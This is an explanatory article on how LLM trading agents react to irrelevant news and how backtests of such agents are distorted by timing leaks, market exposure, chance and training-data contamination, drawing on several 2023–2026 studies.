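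Research on irrelevant text became well known through tests using school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to simple word problems, and the models of the time became much less accurate. Leading models now solve far harder problems, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Later experiments made the task harder by adding much more text. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Levy and colleagues in which a model had to find two facts in a long text and use both to answer a question. Models did worse when the text contained too much irrelevant material.

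A similar problem occurs when models use news to make forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave small models based on DeepSeek R1 either the latest news update on a question or every update since their first forecast. The longer history did not consistently help. It often made the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models less likely to revise their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters. This may be because the models gave old updates as much weight as new ones. If so, a trading agent that rereads a week of stories about the lightning could treat each one as a new reason to sell.

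Irrelevant news can even make a model misread what a question is about. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) includes a question about an academic programme called MATS, for which the news search returned mostly articles about a trucking exhibition with the same initials. The model took the question to be about the exhibition. The researchers also saw models abandon correct forecasts after reading rumours, and give recent news too much weight compared with longer trends. They found these errors by examining the models' answers and reasoning, which shows that the errors happen but not how often irrelevant news causes them.

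Presentation can also affect whether an agent believes a report. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that surface signs of credibility can determine an agent's trade even when the claim stays the same, although this result concerns false reports rather than true but immaterial ones. A tester who compares a vivid story with a dull one should make both look equally credible, or the test will partly measure how much the agent trusts each story.

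### From one choice to a working agent

Zheng assigned the pictures at random, so the result is good evidence that they caused the difference in models' choices. The stock's past payoffs were the same, on average, before positive and negative pictures, so they cannot explain the difference. But random assignment does not show which feature of the pictures was responsible. The positive pictures may have differed from the negative ones in several ways besides emotion, such as how often they showed money or success. A model may also have taken a picture of a cheerful investor as a hint about the stock, despite the instructions.

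How well these choices predict a trading agent's behavior is harder to judge. Almost nothing came between the picture and the choice in Zheng's experiment, whereas several pages of prices, holdings and other news may separate the lightning story from the decision in a trading agent's prompt. The probability estimates changed when Zheng moved the question asking for them closer to the picture, which suggests that distance weakens the effect.

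Memory could strengthen this effect. The models in Zheng's experiment kept their conversation history for six rounds, then started again with an empty one. A trading agent may save a note such as "investors alarmed by lightning strike" and read it every morning, long after the story has left the news feed.

Tools could reduce an agent's overreaction or make it worse. An agent that searches the web might find the spokesman's statement about the factory, or thirty more articles about the lightning.

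A trading agent can also make smaller mistakes than Zheng's models, which had to choose entirely between the stock and the bond. The agent can sell just a few shares, and a position limit can stop it from selling more. But a mistaken sale lasts until the agent buys the shares back, whereas Zheng's models got a new choice each round.

Small effects can add up over many stories. Suppose each vivid but irrelevant story raises the chance of an unnecessary sale by three percentage points, about the size of the effect that may have remained in GPT-5.4. If the effects are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary sale after 20 such stories is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Many customers' agents may also make the same mistake on the same morning if they use the same model and read the same feed. Zheng argues that such errors would not cancel out across investors and could move prices.

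Lee and colleagues tested a commercial system that forecasts share returns for institutional investors. They measured how well its ranking of stocks matched the stocks' actual ranking by return in the next quarter. Their figures imply that the match was about an eighth weaker when the system read ordinary summaries than when it read the full documents. The test covered three quarters and about 100 companies, so chance could account for some of the drop.

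That system produces forecasts and does not manage a portfolio. Trading tests that give agents another company's headlines come closer to real use, but they replace both the relevant and the irrelevant news.

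## How backtests go wrong on timing, market exposure and chance

A trading test that swaps headlines is a backtest, so it can make an agent look skilful for reasons unrelated to how it reads news. The agent may see headlines too early, hold stocks while the whole market rises, or be lucky. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark, rta-bench-1, that measures all three.

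The benchmark replays three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise from January to 11 November 2026. An agent starts each period with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of 56 large American stocks. After every fifth market close, it receives recent prices, its own holdings, a description of market conditions and up to three headlines per stock from the previous 72 hours. It replies once with its orders, which are carried out at the next morning's opening price and incur trading costs.

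A headline reaches the agent only if it came out before the close. If a headline has a date but no time, the benchmark dates it to the end of that day, so any mistake can only make the news late. Six models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the 91 runs in the main study.

### A headline five minutes after the close

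Suppose the pump maker's shares close at $50.00 at 16:00, and the company publishes its loan notice at 16:05. The shares open at $49.00 the next morning and close at $49.05. An agent that reads the notice can first trade at $49.00 in the regular session, so a short sale loses 0.1% by that day's close.

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, which puts the 16:05 notice in the same row as the 16:00 price. Such a backtest lets the agent sell short at $50.00, before the notice existed, and records a gain of 1.9%.

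*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measured this error with a simple rule and no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. On the 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched by date and traded from close to close, but lost 6.7 when each headline was replayed at its publication time and traded from the next open.

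The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points when the backtest matched headlines by date, but lost an average of 8.3 when it replayed the headlines correctly. The figures imply that the other 266 trades in the date-matched version lost about 15 basis points on average, so all of the rule's apparent profit came from trades nobody could have made.

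The same error can corrupt a test of which news matters. The study had GPT-5.6 Luna sort headlines into 11 types, such as earnings, mergers and executive changes, and label each headline as good, bad or neutral for the stock. Counting good and bad news separately gives 22 kinds. For each kind, the study measured whether stocks beat SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over the next day if the news was good, or trailed it if the news was bad.

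Five of the 22 kinds of news seemed to predict the next day's return, at roughly the 5% significance level, when news and returns were matched by date, but none did when the news was replayed correctly. After bad earnings news, for example, the move in the expected direction shrank from 0.79% to 0.08%.

As with late articles, this shows only that investors had already reacted, not that earnings are immaterial. But the date-matched result also depends on when each kind of news tends to come out, so it isn't a sound measure of materiality either. About 39% of new earnings headlines appeared after the close, compared with 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings. If an analyst downgrades the pump maker at 10:00, the shares react before 16:00, and a return measured from that day's close misses the whole move, whereas it would capture the reaction to an earnings report released at 16:05. A tester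 could easily conclude that earnings matter and ratings don't, when part of the difference comes from the time of publication.

The same error would distort an agent's score. If an agent sold far too much after the 16:05 loan notice, a date-matched backtest would credit it with the overnight fall on every extra share, so the overreaction would look like good judgement.

Backtests that use only prices have different weak points. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one timing rule at a time in backtests of ordinary forecasting models. When a simple linear model could use a full day's prices and still buy at that morning's open, its Sharpe ratio in American stocks rose from 0.68 to more than 22, which no real strategy achieves. But letting four types of more complex model trade at the same close they had just used for their forecasts raised the Sharpe ratio by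 an average of only 0.07.

Trading at the same close is therefore a minor fault with price data, which end at 16:00. It is more serious with news matched by date, because the backtest can trade at 16:00 on news published as late as midnight. A developer who adds headlines to an old price-based backtest can turn this minor fault into a large source of false profit.

### Scrambling the future to find leaks

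rta-bench-1 also tests each run for such leaks, because reading the code does not reliably rule them out. The program picks a cut day and replaces every later price and headline with a random one. It then replays the agent's recorded orders and rebuilds the prompts the agent would have received. If any prompt up to the cut differs from the original by even one character, information from after the cut has leaked into it. The check needs no new calls to the model, so it costs almost nothing.

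The position of the cut matters because the agent decides only every fifth day. Suppose it decides on days 5, 10 and 15, and a bug adds the next day's return to each prompt. With the cut on day 12, the prompt on day 10 contains the return for day 11. The program doesn't scramble returns from before the cut, so this prompt doesn't change. The prompt on day 15 would change, but the check ignores prompts after the cut. The check reveals the bug only if the cut falls on a decision day, such as day 10, because the program then scrambles the leaked return.

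The benchmark's software originally placed three cuts in each period, at 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through. If the cuts fell at random, at least one would land on a decision day about 49% of the time. Two landed on decision days in 2022, one in 2020 and none in 2026.

To measure the consequences, the study planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each period, 48 leaks in all. The four kinds were news matched by date, the next day's return, headline times read four hours early, and some headlines dated three days early. The fixed cuts caught 36 leaks and missed the other 12, which were all the leaks reaching only one day ahead in the 2026 runs. After the study moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 with no false alarms.

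The check relies on correct timestamps in the news feed. If a website rewrites an article on Thursday and keeps Monday's date, the scrambling leaves the rewritten text in place, and the run still passes the check.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, warn that this happens with live web searches. Pages change after publication, and search engines rank old pages partly by how many people later clicked on or linked to them. An agent that searches the web during a backtest may therefore find the articles that turned out to be important, even if they all have old dates. A copy of the feed saved at the time avoids both problems.

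Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias. Some of the others may have avoided the bias without discussing it, but readers cannot assume they did.

### Separating exposure from skill

Even with perfect timing, an agent can make money just by holding stocks while the market rises. To remove this effect, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* compares each agent's daily returns with four factors, which are the returns of broad groups of stocks:

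> return above T-bills = alpha + b(1) × market + b(2) × size + b(3) × growth + b(4) × momentum + error

The market factor is SPY's return minus the return on T-bills, which are short-term American government debt and nearly risk-free. The size factor is the return of small companies minus SPY's, and the growth factor is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index minus SPY's. Momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each b measures the agent's exposure to a factor, or how strongly its returns move with it, and alpha is the part of its return that the factors don't explain.

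Suppose an agent beats T-bills by 5 percentage points in a year when the market beats them by 10. Its market exposure of 0.6 accounts for 6 points. It also has a growth exposure of 0.2, which adds another point because growth stocks beat SPY by 5 points that year. Together these exposures should have earned it 7 points, so its alpha is −2 points. This means that its choice of stocks within those groups reduced its return, even though the agent made money overall.

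If gains and losses both count as positive amounts, exposure makes up 7 of the 9 points in this example, or 78%, which is also the median for the 91 runs. Because losses are added rather than subtracted, this percentage measures the size of exposure relative to the other parts, not its share of the profit.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. For a single run, this is weak evidence that the agent lacked skill, because a year of returns is so noisy that alpha would have to reach about 14% a year to pass the test. An agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 22 years of similar data before its expected result reached the threshold. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%), so the agents as a group probably had no useful skill at picking stocks.

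*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with ten other models that traded large Chinese stocks between January 2024 and April 2026. These agents saw prices but no news. Five of them beat the index, which gained 37%, but after the researchers removed market and style effects, nine of the ten had lost money through stock selection. The median run of GPT-5.5 gained 61%. On average over its runs, exposure contributed 51.8 percentage points and stock selection subtracted 14.9. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose stock selection made money, and it added 0.2 points.

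### A stock list chosen with hindsight

The choice of stocks can inflate returns before the agent makes any decision. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are large today, but someone choosing stocks in January 2020 could not have known which companies would be. Equal investments in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, while SPY gained 17.2%. An agent that picked from the list at random would probably have beaten the market by a wide margin.

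The four factors may not remove all of this advantage, so the study also compared each purchase or sale with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector of the list. The random stocks also benefit from hindsight, so the comparison is fair. An agent without skill should average the 50th percentile of these random trades, and the agents averaged the 54th. When the study replaced whole portfolios in the same way, the agents averaged the 48th.

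A better solution is to use the list of companies that an investor would have had at the time, including those that later failed. Only about two of the 164 papers that Kong and colleagues reviewed (1.2%) mentioned the bias from leaving out failed companies. When the agents being tested read news, leaving out these companies also removes some of the most important bad news. If every company in the test survived, an agent that ignores reports of unpaid debts will rarely lose money as a result.

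### How much luck one run contains

In rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only their random seed differed. The seed only decides which alias hides each company's name, so it should not affect how good the decisions are. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, and some of them had only one run.

If the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. A tester would then need about 37 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models. More runs average out the model's randomness, but every run contains the same crashes and rallies, so the tester would still know only which model did better in that market.

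Chance also inflates the best result when a developer tries many versions of an agent. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally good versions of a prompt once each. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the best of the 20 will beat their average by about 8.6 points. If the developer publishes only that version, readers will see a large improvement that does not exist. The usual protection is to choose the prompt on one period and report its results on a separate one.

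Relevance tests have the same problem. If a tester examines 22 kinds of news that have no effect, at least one has a 68% chance of passing the 5% test, assuming the tests are independent. When the correctly timed data was tested over five days instead of one, 2 of the 22 kinds passed: good earnings news and good news about a company's sector. Chance would produce two or more passes about 30% of the time. Slow price moves after good earnings are well documented in other research, so the earnings result may be real, but this test alone could not establish that.

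### Long backtests and recent ones

One way to reduce the role of luck is to test over many more years. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FINSABER, a testing framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and selects stocks from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. The researchers used it to retest two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which had reported good results over about six months on a few famous stocks.

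FinMem's results from trading Microsoft shares show how easily backtest results can change. Its developers reported a gain of 23.3% between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues repeated the test over the same months, FinMem gained 12.8% with GPT-4o and lost 7.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Another paper tested FinMem over a period two months longer and reported a loss of 22.0%, although Microsoft's shares rose by about a third in that time. The extra months may not explain the whole difference, since the two papers may have used different settings.

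Over the full two decades, the agents did worse than buying shares and keeping them. With randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's highest was 6.6% a year, on stocks with strong recent gains, but an alpha at least that far from zero would appear by chance about a third of the time.

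The long test period has drawbacks. GPT-4o mini's training data may cover much of it, though Li and colleagues argue that this should have helped the agents. FINSABER also indexes its news by date, so it does not distinguish a headline at 10:00 from one at 16:05. Running a language model over 20 years is expensive, so the researchers used a small, cheap one for the long tests.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on dates after their training cutoffs. The agents traded 20 large American stocks every morning from 3 March to 30 June 2025, with up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. Each model ran three times, with no trading costs.

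That window contains only 82 trading days. Kimi-K2, the model that ranked first on a combination of return and risk, gained 1.9%, while an equal investment in all 20 stocks gained 0.4%. Kimi-K2's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the standard error of their average is about 1 point, and the lead of 1.5 points could easily be luck. The ranking also depended on the months chosen. GPT-OSS-120B was last in a falling market from January to April 2025 and first in a rising one from May to August.

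A recent test window also works only until newer models are trained on data from that period. GPT-5.6 Luna's training data run to February 2026, so they may cover everything that happened during StockBench's original test. The benchmark's developers plan to keep moving the window forward, but new models will then be tested on a different market from old ones, and their returns will no longer be comparable. The developers could rerun the old models on the new dates, as long as those models are still available.

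### Why profit does not reveal overreaction

An agent that sells the pump maker's shares after the lightning strike may still make money. If the shares fall 3% the next day because a competitor cuts its prices, the backtest will record a good sale, and a loss for an agent that correctly ignored the lightning. Over many such events the gains and losses tend to cancel out, because irrelevant news does not predict the next price move.

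The only reliable loss is the cost of trading, which is tiny. If an agent with $100,000 sells $2,500 of shares (2.5% of its capital) after the lightning and buys them back the next day, the two trades cost $2.50 at 5 basis points each. Making this mistake 50 times a year costs $125, or about 0.1% of its capital. The standard deviation between runs of the same model in rta-bench-1 was about 37 times as large. A paired test could easily detect the mistake because it measures the 2.5-point change in position directly.

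Overreaction can look like prudence when the market falls. In 2022 all six models in rta-bench-1 lost less than SPY on average, because they kept much of their money out of stocks. An agent that sold after every alarming headline that year, important or not, would also have held plenty of cash and lost less. The same agent would have missed much of the recovery in the second half of 2020.

Calculating alpha does not solve this problem, because the factors can absorb the effects of overreaction. An agent that buys whatever is in the news will probably hold many stocks that have recently risen, and the regression will attribute part of its return to momentum. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents favoured volatile stocks with large recent moves, but those agents were given no news, so headlines cannot have been the reason. An alpha of zero could come from an agent that overreacts to everything,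 one that ignores the news, or one that reads it perfectly but too late to profit.

A backtest is still useful as a source of realistic decisions. The records from rta-bench-1 contain enough to rebuild the exact prompt behind every trade. A tester could build paired tests from those prompts.

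## When the model remembers what happened next

When a prompt is rebuilt from 2020 or 2022, the model may have learned in training what happened next. A model released in 2026 was probably trained on the headlines of March 2020 and on later articles explaining how the panic ended. Look-ahead bias is the use of information that did not exist at the time of the decision, and contamination is look-ahead bias that comes from the model's training. The scrambling check cannot detect contamination, because the prompt contains nothing from the future.

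Contamination usually makes an agent look more profitable than it is, and in a test of vivid news it can also make the agent look less prone to overreaction than it is. Famous false alarms are the most convenient events for such a test, but they are also the events a model is most likely to have read about, along with explanations of why they didn't matter. An agent could ignore them because it remembers those explanations, and still overreact to an obscure event of the same kind.

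In Wang and Saxena's study, GPT-5.6 Luna usually cited the need for confirmation when it resisted the hoaxes of 2013 and 2023. But it may simply have recognised those two, which are more recent than the fake Emulex press release it believed and were known far beyond the financial press.

Models know more about recent years and prominent companies. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of American companies. Llama-3-70B came within 10% of the right figure for 54% of companies in 2017, but for only 6% in 1995. A tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. It also multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2, because the model less often declined to answer. A confident answer about a famous company may therefore be either a memory or a guess.

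### How memory enters a forecast

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe contamination with two equations:

> outcome = best forecast from the news + surprise
>
> model's forecast = best forecast from the news + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the news. L is how strongly the model memorised the outcome for that company and date, from 0 to 1. γ (gamma) is how much the model uses such memories when forecasting, also from 0 to 1. Forecasts are contaminated only when both L and γ are above 0, so a model that memorised the outcome perfectly but has a γ of 0 still makes uncontaminated forecasts.

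Suppose a headline justifies a forecast of +1% and the shares then rise 5%, a surprise of 4 percentage points. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the model forecasts 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.6%. It is off by 2.4 points, while the best forecaster who didn't remember the outcome would have been off by 4.

The second equation can also be written as a weighted average:

> model's forecast = (1 − γL) × best forecast from the news + γL × outcome

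Gao and colleagues assume that the model reads the news correctly. If it overreacts instead, the same weights apply to its mistaken forecast rather than the best one, and memory could hide the mistake. Suppose the lightning strike had become famous, and the pump maker's shares did not move after either the strike or the stationery notice. Without memory, the model would forecast −3% after the strike and −0.5% after the notice, so vividness adds 2.5 percentage points to its reaction. If γ is 1, and L is 0.8 for the strike and 0.1 for the notice, the forecasts become −0.6% and −0.45%, and the measured effect of vividness falls to 0.15 points.

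Memory can also look like overreaction. If the shares fell 3% the next day because a competitor cut its prices, a model with the same memory would forecast −2.4% after the lightning strike, even if it correctly judged the strike irrelevant. A paired test removes this error if the date alone triggers the memory, because the error then appears in both runs, but not if the story triggers it, because only one run contains the story.

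### Testing for memory, then for its use

To measure L, Gao and colleagues gave a model a company's name, its ticker and a date, but no news, and asked whether the shares had closed up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly. L is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down".

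The model was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated training cutoff of December 2023. The researchers matched these answers with 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. On about 42% of the company-days, the model assigned nearly all the probability to "unknown". On about 23%, L was at least 0.95. The yearly average peaked in 2020, at about 0.88. On one day that July, Kodak's shares rose as much as 318% after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only Kodak's name and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. L stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, after the cutoff.

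A high L could still be misplaced confidence, so the first test checks whether the model's probability of "up" minus its probability of "down" predicts the actual return. Before the cutoff it did, with returns about 0.26 percentage points higher when the model was certain of "up" than when it leaned neither way. The relation held only in the half of the sample with higher L, so the model had memorised some outcomes.

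The second test asks whether those memories enter forecasts made from news. The model rated each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, much as in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study. The researchers then estimated:

> next-day return = b(1) × rating + b(2) × L + b(3) × rating × L + error

The regression also controls for each company's and each day's average return. If the model uses its memory, its ratings should predict returns better where L is high, so b(3) should be positive. Each step up in the rating was associated with a return 0.14% higher when L was 0 and 0.30% higher when L was 1, a statistically significant difference. A positive b(3) indicates that γ is above zero but does not measure γ's size.

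The model's confidence in its rating cannot replace this test. Adding that confidence to the regression hardly changed b(3), so confidence and memory are separate.

The positive b(3) may also partly reflect volatility. Share prices swung much more than usual in 2020, when L was also highest. Because the rating has only three levels, a "good" headline would have gone with a larger return that year even without any memory. Allowing for each day's average return does not remove this difference in scale.

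The check on 2024 is inconclusive. The coefficient b(3) was no longer significant, but L was practically zero for every company, so the regression had almost no variation in L to use. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, at 0.44% per step compared with 0.21% in the earlier years. The model could therefore interpret headlines without knowing the outcome, and a simple before-and-after comparison of its accuracy would have shown no sign of contamination.

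Gao and colleagues repeated both tests on 106,994 earnings calls, using the model to predict companies' investment spending from each call. L was below 0.2 in 96% of cases, and b(3) was only just significant. Models seem to remember dramatic share prices much better than routine accounts.

### What trading models remember

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested newer models by asking how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows, again without supplying any data. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (interval −0.05 to 0.55). The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2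 3B.

Wang did the same with earnings announcements. Given only the ticker and the dates, Luna correctly predicted the direction of the price reaction for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Only 137 of the 598 announcements came after the cutoff, so the drop of 5.9 points could be due to chance. Clearer evidence of memory is that Luna traded on 173 of the earlier announcements and none of the later ones. Over the whole sample, Luna was right 57.9% of the time without any news, while no agent that read the news exceeded 54.5%.

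These results show that L is high for some models. Wang tested whether a trading agent uses its memory by running the same decisions with the real company names and dates, and then with such details hidden. Before the model's cutoff, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement with names and 1.4 with them hidden. After the cutoff, the agent with names lost 25.5 basis points per announcement.

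Memory explains only part of the fall from +32.6 to −25.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a stated cutoff of January 2025, so the events before it are from 2020 and 2022 and those after it are from 2026. The agents mostly bought before announcements, and buying before every announcement was very profitable in 2020 but lost money in 2026. Comparing named and blind runs is fairer because both cover the same events. Names raised the Gemini agent's alpha by 30.3 basis points before the cutoff (95% interval 16.5 to 46.2) and lowered it by 22.0 afterwards (95% interval for the change −44.9 to +0.2).

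The other models tested on both sides of their cutoffs did not show this pattern. For Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, including names changed the result by no more than 7 basis points in either period. In a separate task, Luna forecast the next 20 days from the same market data with and without names, and including them lowered its AUC by 0.047. Luna had memorized a great deal but, judging by these results, did not use it, which in Gao and colleagues' terms means a high L and a γ near zero.

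That is reassuring about Luna in those tasks, but γ can change with the task. The Gemini agent that reasoned in several steps did better with names only before the cutoff, while a version that decided in one step did better with names in both periods. Names also helped Gemini most in the data's most dramatic months. When the agent had to predict which stocks would fall a further 10% after bad news, its AUC in 2020 was 0.73 with names and 0.57 with names hidden.

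### Stated cutoffs and web searches

The obvious remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, but developers' stated cutoffs are approximate. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a training-data date of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an outside estimate of July 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add newer text in later stages of training. A model's release date is a safer limit because, unless the developer has updated the model since, its training data cannot include text written after that date.

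A stated cutoff can also be too late. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, the same model that Gao and colleagues used, and found that its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, but that it claimed to know facts dated up to early 2023. Since L measures the model's readiness to answer, some of the high values for 2022 and 2023 may reflect guesses. The first test does not rule this out because it pools all the years.

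A model's claim not to know something is also unreliable. Among the facts it claimed not to know, Llama-3.3-70B answered 75% correctly for the period it knew about and 33% for later dates. Telling a model to ignore later events does not work either. Asking GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of facts it claimed to know from 39% to 1%, but hardly changed its accuracy.

Even with a reliable cutoff, few events are recent enough to use. Wang's cleanest sample starts in July 2026, after the stated cutoff of every model tested, and contains 75 announcements. A model would have to call more than 62.7% of them correctly to beat chance, compared with 54.2% in the full sample. A tester looking for vivid but irrelevant events in the same months would probably find far fewer than 75.

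An agent that can search the web may also find later events that its model never learned about. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. Both let later information through, often enough to inflate forecasting scores substantially. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), searching a copy of the web saved at the time prevents this only if the search method is also old or simple enough to contain no later knowledge.

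Other remedies try to make older events usable. They differ in cost and in whether they work with a commercial model whose inner workings the tester cannot see:

| Remedy | Main cost | Works with a closed commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names and dates | Loses information that the agent needs | Yes |
| Train a model only on old text | Training from scratch, and a weaker model | No, because it replaces the model |
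| Correct the model's word scores | Extra computing for every answer | Only if the provider reveals enough of the scores |
| Filter out remembered cases | Scoring every prompt, with little evidence of benefit | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Invent the events | Writing and checking the stories | Yes |

### What blind runs hide from the agent

A good blind run hides more than the company's name. The version in rta-bench-1 replaces dates with day numbers, sets every share price to 100 on the first day, and masks the company's best-known people and products. It also rescales per-share amounts in headlines, so an analyst's price target stays the same percentage above or below the share price. Wang scanned 4,830 blind prompts and found no ticker, company name, year or date in any of them.

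The model may still recognise a famous event from the story itself. Kodak is one of the few companies whose share price has tripled after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients in a pandemic. A tester could remove those details too, but the story would then be less vivid.

Hiding details can also make an agent worse at its job. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs suggest deeper trouble if the company is a struggling retailer, but may suggest disciplined management if it is a highly profitable technology company. If the text says only that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees, the reader cannot tell which interpretation is right.

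The researchers tested this by having GPT-4o mini read earnings calls and estimate the chance that the company's credit rating would be cut in the following year. All the calls in the main test came after the model's cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its estimates were still more accurate with the original text than with either of two anonymised versions. The estimate from the anonymised text added no significant information beyond the estimate from the original.

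They then asked the model to score ten credit risks and quote the evidence for each score. About 41% of the lost accuracy arose because anonymising removed evidence or led the model to quote a different passage. The other 59% arose because the model read the same passage differently. The researchers found little sign of look-ahead bias in calls from before the cutoff, so anonymising had removed useful information without removing much contamination.

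This loss of information especially affects tests of materiality. The agent can dismiss the broken sign because $5,000 is tiny compared with a $500 million company. If the blind version hides both numbers, the agent can't compare them, and a careful one may sell a few shares just in case. The tester would then record an overreaction that the blinding had caused. Rescaling both amounts by the same factor avoids this.

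The gap between named and blind runs therefore reflects both the model's memory of what happened next and the information lost by hiding the company's name. A gap that exists before the model's training cutoff and disappears afterwards suggests memory. In Wang's test of buying after bad news, the advantage of seeing the name did not shrink after the cutoff, so it may have come from knowing what kind of company the news was about.

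### Models that have read only old text

If a model is trained only on text from before the test period, and that text is dated correctly, its training data cannot include the outcomes. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced a series of such instruction-following models, including one trained on text up to 1999. That model could be used to replay the Emulex hoax of 2000, which happened after its training text ends, but not the 1998 front-page story about EntreMed, which falls within the training period.

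Dated models also allow researchers to measure how much memory adds to returns. *DatedGPT* (2026) scored each year's headlines with a model trained only on text up to the year before, then scored all the headlines again with the latest model in the same series. With the PIT-4B series, the average return of a portfolio based on the scores rose from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points. With DatedGPT's own instruction-following models, it rose from 28.3 to 33.0. Contamination therefore added at most about 10% and 17% to these returns, since some of the gain may have come from the newer models' better ability to interpret headlines. Larger commercial models may have memorized more than these small ones.

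The main drawback of dated models is their lower quality. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* compares its series with ordinary models that have one to three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are very small by current standards. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes larger dated models, with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Their common-sense reasoning and language comprehension approach those of Gemma-3-4B and the 2023 model LLaMA-7B.

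Dated models are useful for estimating how much contamination inflates a published result, but they cannot show whether a customer's GPT-6 Luna agent would sell after a lightning strike, because they are different and much weaker models.

### Subtracting the memory

A cheaper approach leaves the model as it is and corrects its answers as it writes them. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible word a score, called a logit. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, introduced FINCAD, which calculates these scores twice. One prompt contains the market data and asks for a decision. The other leaves out the data and tells the model to recall what happened. FINCAD then combines the two:

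> corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

α (alpha) is the strength of the correction, not an investment return. Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 when the model is given the data, so it chooses "buy" 73% of the time if those are its only options. From memory alone, "buy" scores 3 and "sell" scores 0. With an α of 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, and the preference for buying disappears.

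FINCAD sets α separately for each company and date. A model may always be optimistic about Nvidia because it rates the company highly, and subtracting that opinion would remove legitimate reasoning. The correction therefore applies only when the model's recall is more confident than usual for that company and its confidence varies between dates.

The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon shares from 2010 to 2020. FINCAD reduced the backtest returns of Qwen2.5-14B by 45% on average. With Nvidia shares, an initial $100,000 grew to $237,000 with FINCAD and $1,089,000 without it. A correction for memory should not change results for a period after the model's cutoff, such as 2025, and FINCAD left the 2025 results unchanged for three of the five stocks.

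They also checked whether FINCAD made old backtests a better guide to new ones. Across 11 models, the average correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings rose from 0.779 to 0.846. Hiding names lowered it to 0.547. But the improvement depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The published results imply that without it, FINCAD would have lowered the correlation from about 0.94 to 0.89.

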